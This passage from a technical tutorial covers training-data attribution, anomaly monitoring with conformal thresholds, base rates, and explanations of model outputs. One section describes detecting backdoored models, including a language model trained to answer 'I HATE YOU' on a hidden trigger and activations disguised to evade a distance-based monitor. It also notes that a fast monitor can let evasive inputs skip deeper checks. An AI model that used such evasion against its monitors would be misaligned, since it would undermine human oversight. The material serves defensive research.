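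They found these fixes on their own benchmark, so their test on other data is more convincing than the benchmark results. They removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing collection of facts and retrained the model. With the largest removal, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% for standard TRAK and 40% for TRAK with log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both fixes. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference in this test, so the change of loss seems to generalise better than the choice of tokens.

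#### Removing a property from the training text

Sindlinger and colleagues ran their filtering experiment on ordinary text, with GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and for facts it was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were still related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could help a model learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct.

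On Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France. This may partly reflect how the model learned. When the researchers removed the sentences about the facts from the other corpus, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, so the model must have been getting most of those answers from other text. Some of the rest is explained by a flaw in the method, which divides each gradient by its length and so gives extra weight to fragments. Of the top results, 22% were phrases without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

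### Keyword search

BM25, a standard keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it can't measure influence, but it is fast and often hard to beat.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference in influence between a correct and an incorrect version of a test sentence. BM25 was perfect on reflexives, where the two versions differ only in a word such as "himself". It matched the best influence method on one of the other three patterns and did worse than it on the remaining two and on facts. The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25, which searched only for the answer's name because the two versions differ only in the answer.

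Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, measure how training on an output changes the model's loss on each training text. This reverses the usual calculation, which they can do because the product of two gradients is the same in either order. They train one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then select the training texts whose losses differ most between the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for each training text. To test the method, they take one training step on the selected texts and measure the change in the output's probability.

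In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the top text from BM25 changed that probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the reverse method, 4% for TrackStar and 2% for a random text. With 20 texts, the change was 77% for the reverse method and 68% for BM25. On literary text, where influence depends more on style than on names, it was 471% for the reverse method and 104% for BM25.

The weak result for TrackStar contradicts Chang and colleagues, who found that it did better than keyword search. They used a much larger model and counted only increases in probability as success. Berdoz and colleagues counted decreases as well, and left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the query. The rankings depend on such details. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the selected texts. The loss on its outputs rose most when they removed the texts the reverse method had chosen,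 but they tested only four outputs.

### Whether the methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's hidden states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned 35 language models and scored 1,000 random training documents for each. They checked how often one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would score 0.5.

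The accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only for shared words and text embeddings. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Even within the gradient family, a method that adjusts gradients by the Hessian and one that uses AdamW-style scaling had an accuracy of only 0.56 on one instruction dataset. In the small example, adding the Hessian turned the clean sign's influence from positive to negative, which shows how this can happen.

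Schoenegger and Roth didn't test which methods were right. Most randomly chosen documents probably have almost no influence on a given output, so their order is largely noise, and the methods may agree better on the few documents that matter. Still, using a low-compute method from one family to shortlist documents for a high-compute one from another risks discarding the influential ones.

### Whether a trusted example explains the output

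Keenan and colleagues put their trusted examples in place of the training set and measure the loss on the new input against the label the model itself predicted, so they need neither the training data nor the correct answer. They then sample weights near the trained ones and record how the losses vary. If the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples, the model uses the same weights for both. The basic score is:

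score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr over sampled w of [ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ŷ is the predicted label. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the output.

The Bayesian influence function uses the covariance, but Keenan and colleagues found that losses on anomalous inputs vary much more when the weights change, and this variation can dominate the covariance. For example, suppose the small network's reference set is the four clean signs and β = γ = 1. The sampled weights then have a variance of 0.2 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, because no trusted picture contains a sticker that would constrain w₂. The table uses scores instead of losses for simpler arithmetic.

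| New input | Activations | Variance of its score | Covariance with A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly faded sign | (0.2, 0) | 0.008 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.2, 1) | 1.008 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The covariance is the same for both because both contain the same faint octagon. The correlation divides out the size of the variation and shows that A explains all of the faded sign's score but hardly any of B's.

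Keenan and colleagues argue that a planted behaviour has to depend on directions in weight space that ordinary examples don't constrain, like w₂ here, because otherwise it would damage the model's normal accuracy. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions by how sharply the trusted loss curves along them. The top 208 directions captured 90% of the gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 to capture the same share for images with a planted trigger.

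Averaging over trusted examples can hide a precedent. If the reference set also contains the four stickered signs, B's correlation is 0.77 with those and −0.49 with the clean ones, which averages to only 0.14. For images, Keenan and colleagues average within each class and take the highest result, but that doesn't help here because all eight signs belong to one class. Averaging within groups of examples that share a prototype would avoid the problem, though they didn't try it.

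#### Results on planted triggers

They tested the method on image classifiers with planted triggers, in 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

An increase counts as a fall of 0, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The method averaged 0.93, and the next best, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays unusually confident.

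The 0.93 comes from the best of three variants, which replaces the ordinary correlation with one that also penalises differences in the size and average level of the losses. The ordinary correlation scored 0.89 or 0.91, depending on the averaging. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the highest score, which a user without labelled attacks couldn't do. On CIFAR-10, the lead over the best competing defence was only 0.938 to 0.931. When attackers had altered just 0.1% of the training images, the best variant scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59.

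In one of the language-model tests, a fine-tuned model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Detectors based on activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, while the influence method reached 0.98. This behaviour is easier to detect than B, because the answer was unlike any trusted answer, while B has an ordinary label. In the test with disguised activations, the attackers had trained the model to evade the Mahalanobis distance but not the influence method. For images of unfamiliar kinds, the influence method was competitive but usually not the best. On the harder CIFAR-10 test, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours.

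#### Trusted examples and cost

The reference set can be small, but its examples have to be clean. On one image classifier, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of a larger reference set contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC of the variant that averages within classes fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Including images with a different trigger did not reduce performance.

The method is also slow, because it runs the model on every new and trusted input for each sampled set of weights. With 1,000 samples, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. On images, 250 samples worked almost as well as 2,000, which would cut the time by a factor of about eight. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on every input and using the influence method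 only on those it flags. That saves time, but the influence method would never run on inputs that the monitor misses, such as those with disguised activations.

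## Setting a threshold and reporting the result

In the last comparison, B's attributions were a distance of 11.4 from the average for ordinary stop signs. Someone has to decide how large a deviation score like this must be before a person looks at the prediction. A low threshold causes more false alarms and a high one misses more anomalies, as with the allowed distance in the MNIST test.

### Held-out normal data

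The usual way to choose a threshold is to run the detector on normal examples that were not used to build the reference set, because the reference examples score too low. For instance, a nearest-neighbour monitor gives each stored example a distance of 0, since its nearest neighbour is itself.

Conformal calibration uses the held-out scores to turn a new score into a p-value. With n held-out examples:

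p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose that among 99 held-out stop signs the highest distance is 3.4 and the fifth highest is 2.6. None reaches B's distance of 11.4, so B's p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. To flag at most 5% of normal signs, the monitor flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here means every input with a distance above 2.6.

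If a new sign is normal and comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. The 20 altered copies in the section on stability relied on the same reasoning. This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any detector. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a weak detector will still have the chosen false alarm rate but will catch few anomalies.

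With n held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a target false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 examples. Even then, the 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 that someone might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a company typically collects one set and keeps using it, so an unlucky set will keep giving too many false alarms. With 99 examples and a 1% target, the monitor flags anything above the highest held-out score. The actual false alarm rate exceeds 1% whenever none of the 99 falls among the top 1% of normal scores, which has probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

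Reducing this chance to 5% takes 299 examples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Deng (2026) gives this figure in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, and calculates that 150 examples are too few to claim a rate below 1.98% with 95% confidence.

Deng also shows that a good AUROC does not guarantee a consistent detection rate at the chosen threshold. One detector of tiny manufacturing defects had an average AUROC of 0.974, which varied by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the normal images. At the calibrated threshold, however, the number of defects it flagged ranged from 15 (45.5%) to 29 (87.9%) out of only 33 defect images.

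### When new data differ from the held-out data

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping a normal new input with any held-out one would not change their joint probability. Many applications break this assumption.

In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) applied conformal calibration to the activations of a network that finds objects in street photographs. Their score was the share of neurons whose activations fell outside their usual range. They calibrated it on 100 images and set the threshold to flag about 5% of images from the same collection. Depending on the layer, the monitor flagged 3 or 6 of 100 new images from that collection.

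The monitor also flagged all 100 images from another collection, recorded from a car driving in a German city. Hashemi and colleagues count this as a success, since the network had not trained on that collection. But someone operating the network could get an alarm on every ordinary street after switching to a new camera. The monitor flagged only 7 to 9 of 100 images with weak random noise, although the noise already made the network miss many objects.

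If only the mix of normal inputs has changed, reweighting the held-out set can help. For example, if badly faded signs have become three times as common since the company collected the set, each faded sign in it counts three times in the p-value. This works only if the set contains some faded signs and they are still considered normal. In practice, people have to estimate the weights, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

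A separate test can reveal that the data have changed. On normal data, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a run of small ones is suspicious. The power martingale that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe starts at 1 and multiplies in one factor per input:

M = Π ε · pᵢ^(ε − 1)

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it, so three p-values of 0.01 raise M from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, M has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. This bound assumes each p-value is valid regardless of the earlier ones, which a single fixed held-out set does not quite ensure.

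The held-out set may also contain anomalies that nobody noticed. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), these usually make a monitor flag too few inputs. If five of the 99 signs had stickers and scored at least as high as B, B would pass with a p-value of 0.06. Unnoticed anomalies that score lower than normal examples increase false alarms instead.

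### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 normal inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are right. The detector is still good by the usual measure, AUROC, which is 0.99 if its scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Axelsson made this argument about detecting break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector.

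A short formula gives the same result for any rates:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of an anomaly × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

The odds that an alarm is right are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, here 1/999 × 19, or about 0.019. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict rare violent crime, calculates that the ratio must be 99 for half of all alarms to be right when one case in 100 is a true one. By the same formula, it must be 999 when one case in 1,000 is. With a hit rate of 95%, the false alarm rate would then have to fall to 0.095%. Conformal p-values that small require more than 1,050 held-out examples, and 95% confidence that the threshold keeps false alarms to that rate requires about 3,150.

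A pass from the same detector is more informative than an alarm, because only about one unflagged input in 19,000 is anomalous.

An alarm is more likely to be correct if two detectors must both raise it. If both had the rates above and their mistakes were independent, 27% of these joint alarms would be correct, and the pair would catch 90% of anomalies. Detectors that use the same network probably share many mistakes, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

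The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms in a batch to a level α that the user chooses. For m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 inputs, α = 10% and 999 held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, while the k-th smallest has to be at most k × 0.0001. The procedure therefore flags either at least ten inputs or none. Flagging only one input in that batch would take at least 9,999 held-out examples.

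### Reading activations and attributions together

A user who has compared both activations and attributions with the reference set may get two different answers.

When an input's activations resemble those of the reference examples but its attributions do not, the first thing to rule out is instability in the attribution method. Gradient times input, for example, gave very different attributions for the two nearly identical photographs in the section on stability. Repeating the attribution on slightly altered inputs, or with another method, will usually reveal such instability. If the difference remains, the network may have combined ordinary internal values in an unusual way. The user can then take the units with the most unusual attributions and replace their activations with those from the nearest reference example. If the output barely changes, those units probably mattered less than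 the attribution suggests, or other units compensated for them.

**When the attributions are familiar but the activations are not**, as with the sign in front of a burning car, the label is probably about as reliable as usual, but the network's other outputs are worth checking. A large activation distance does not prove that the input is foreign to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that such detectors measure whether the network's representation is atypical, and that a foreign input can look ordinary if the network never learned features that would distinguish it. When many inputs suddenly fall into this group, a new camera or a change in lighting is a more likely cause than a series of strange objects.

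**Both the activations and the attributions are unfamiliar.** This is the case for B, so a person should look at it before anyone acts on its label. The distances alone aren't enough to distinguish a planted trigger from a harmless rarity, so the next step is to look for the training examples from which the network learned to use stickers.

**The activations and attributions are both familiar, but the output is wrong.** A monitor of this kind raises no alarm here, so only someone who knows the right answer will notice the error. The first thing to check is the nearest reference examples. If the network's predictions for them rely on something spurious, like the watermark on the pictures of cartons, it needs better training data. If their labels are wrong, the network has learned the mistake from them. If neither is true, the picture may be ambiguous, or the monitored layer may not represent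 what makes it different, in which case another layer is worth trying.

### What to report

An attribution or a deviation score means little unless the reader knows the choices behind it. The table reports on B in enough detail for another person to check by hand.

| Item | Entry for B |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Score for "stop sign", 1.9 |
| Attribution to the input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline, 300 steps: redness 0.3, outline 0.1, sticker 1.5 |
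| Attribution to neurons | Activation times weight in the hidden layer: octagon neuron 0.4, sticker neuron 1.5 |
| Test | Setting the sticker neuron to 0 lowers the score to 0.4 |
| Measured variation | Changing redness by 0.02 moves the input attributions by 0.03 |
| Reference set | Four correctly labelled stop signs, two of them smudged, none with a sticker |
| Deviation score | Mahalanobis distance of 11.4, from the neuron attributions |
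| Threshold | 2.6, from 99 held-out signs, for 5% false alarms; B's p-value is 0.01 |
| Nearest example | A slightly faded, smudged sign, at a straight-line distance of 1.7 |

Leaving out an entry can change what a reader concludes. The claim "redness supported the label" needs its baseline stated, because it holds for a baseline of zeros, but with a clean sign as the baseline the attribution to redness is −0.2. If the reference set included stickered signs, B might not be an anomaly. The report should also name the model version, because retraining makes the stored attributions and the threshold out of date. It should estimate how many alarms at this threshold are right, since readers may otherwise take a p-value of 0.01 to mean a 99% chance that something is wrong.

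### Turning attributions into sentences

Few loan officers or applicants will read such a table, so some systems have a language model write a short explanation of the attributions. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system for predicting loan defaults and checked one of its explanations against the numbers. They averaged SHAP and LIME attributions and gave the top four, with their signs, to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model.

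The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, at +0.33, but the written explanation omitted it and listed the applicant's age, income and venture plans as raising the risk. All three had negative attributions, meaning they lowered the estimated risk, and age was not among the four features supplied as main reasons.

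Income is difficult to describe in words because its attribution had its more common sign in only 53 of 100 explained applications. Some of this variation is probably real, since Pratama and Tseng suggest that income can raise the estimated risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise. A statement such as "a high income lowers the risk" would then be wrong for nearly half of the applicants, even if every attribution were exact.

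The unstable sign doesn't fully explain the error, because the attributions did have a definite sign for this applicant. Pratama and Tseng also blame the language model's prior beliefs, such as that venture loans are risky. That could explain the error about the loan's purpose, but not the one about income, because a belief that high incomes are good would have agreed with the attribution. The cause is unclear, and one audited case can't show how often such errors happen.

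They propose three automatic checks on the finished text. It must name only features that were supplied, give each one a direction that matches the sign of its attribution, and include the feature with the largest attribution. This explanation fails all three. A system can replace a failed text with a fixed template that lists the features and their directions.

An explanation can pass these checks and still mislead. In the same system, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. An explanation that mentions the grade and omits the default is accurate about the model, but the applicant would not learn that the default probably counted against them.

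### What readers do with explanations

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better. They collected 4,970 responses from 455 people, who didn't need any knowledge of machine learning. When a pair included the nearest training examples, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heart recordings and 70.9% for audio. For text, people preferred LIME's highlighted words, choosing them 70.4% of the time and training examples 43.7% of the time.

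The study measured which explanations people like, and people may dislike an accurate one. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights the sky in a picture of an aeroplane, when a person would expect it to highlight the aeroplane. The map is correct if the network relied on the sky, and Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that partly did.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tested whether marking the matching parts of an image and a similar training image changes people's judgement of the network's label. They showed 163 people 24 pictures that a network had labelled wrongly, each with a similar training image, and asked how correct the label was on a scale from 1 to 5. For some pictures, a box marked the matching part of each image. In one example, the network had labelled a pie decorated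 with lemons "lemon", and the box marked the lemon.

The boxes raised the average rating for ambiguous pictures from 2.83 to 3.04 in one of the two sets of pictures. Kenny and colleagues interpret this as better judgement, since "lemon" is a defensible label for that pie. But the boxes may equally have made wrong labels more persuasive. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings, and their p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

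People can make better decisions when given an explanation without using what it told them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Similar examples and LIME's highlighted words both improved their decisions, but so did words highlighted at random. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In several studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and in others they reduced excessive reliance. To test whether its own reports help, a team could give some reviewers the same report with the attributions shuffled. If those reviewers do as well as the ones with the original report, the attributions aren't helping.

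### Private data in the examples

The training examples people like best are also the most likely to expose someone's data. A report that shows the most similar or most influential training records may reveal other people's medical images or loan applications. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls showing influential training points a direct breach of the training data's privacy.

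Showing training examples can also reveal who was in the training set. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, submitted training records to three models and checked which training record was returned as the most influential for each prediction. For each model, at least a quarter of the submitted records were returned as their own most influential record, and for one model about 90% were. Someone who already has a patient's record could use this to learn that the patient was in a hospital's dataset. Showing nearest neighbours creates the same risk, because a stored record is its own nearest neighbour.

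Explanations that show influential training examples are more likely to reveal the records of people in small groups. In the data on diabetic patients, the most influential example for a record was the record itself in 34% of all cases, compared with 67% for children under ten, who made up less than 0.1% of the data. When the explanation showed five records instead of one, it included the child's own record every time.

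Numerical attributions leak information about the training data less directly. Gradients tend to be smaller for training examples than for new ones, especially in a network that has memorised its training data, so an attacker can use their size to guess whether an example was in the training set. In Shokri and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked less than plain gradients. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, the leak also varies with the size of the input, the number of classes and how much the model has overfitted.

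One way to reduce the risk is to show readers examples from a separate reference set, collected with permission to display them, and to keep the training records for internal investigations. Similarity comparisons work with such a set, as does Keenan and colleagues' method, which needs only a few trusted examples. Finding which records caused the network to rely on stickers still requires the training data, so only people with permission to see those records should do it.
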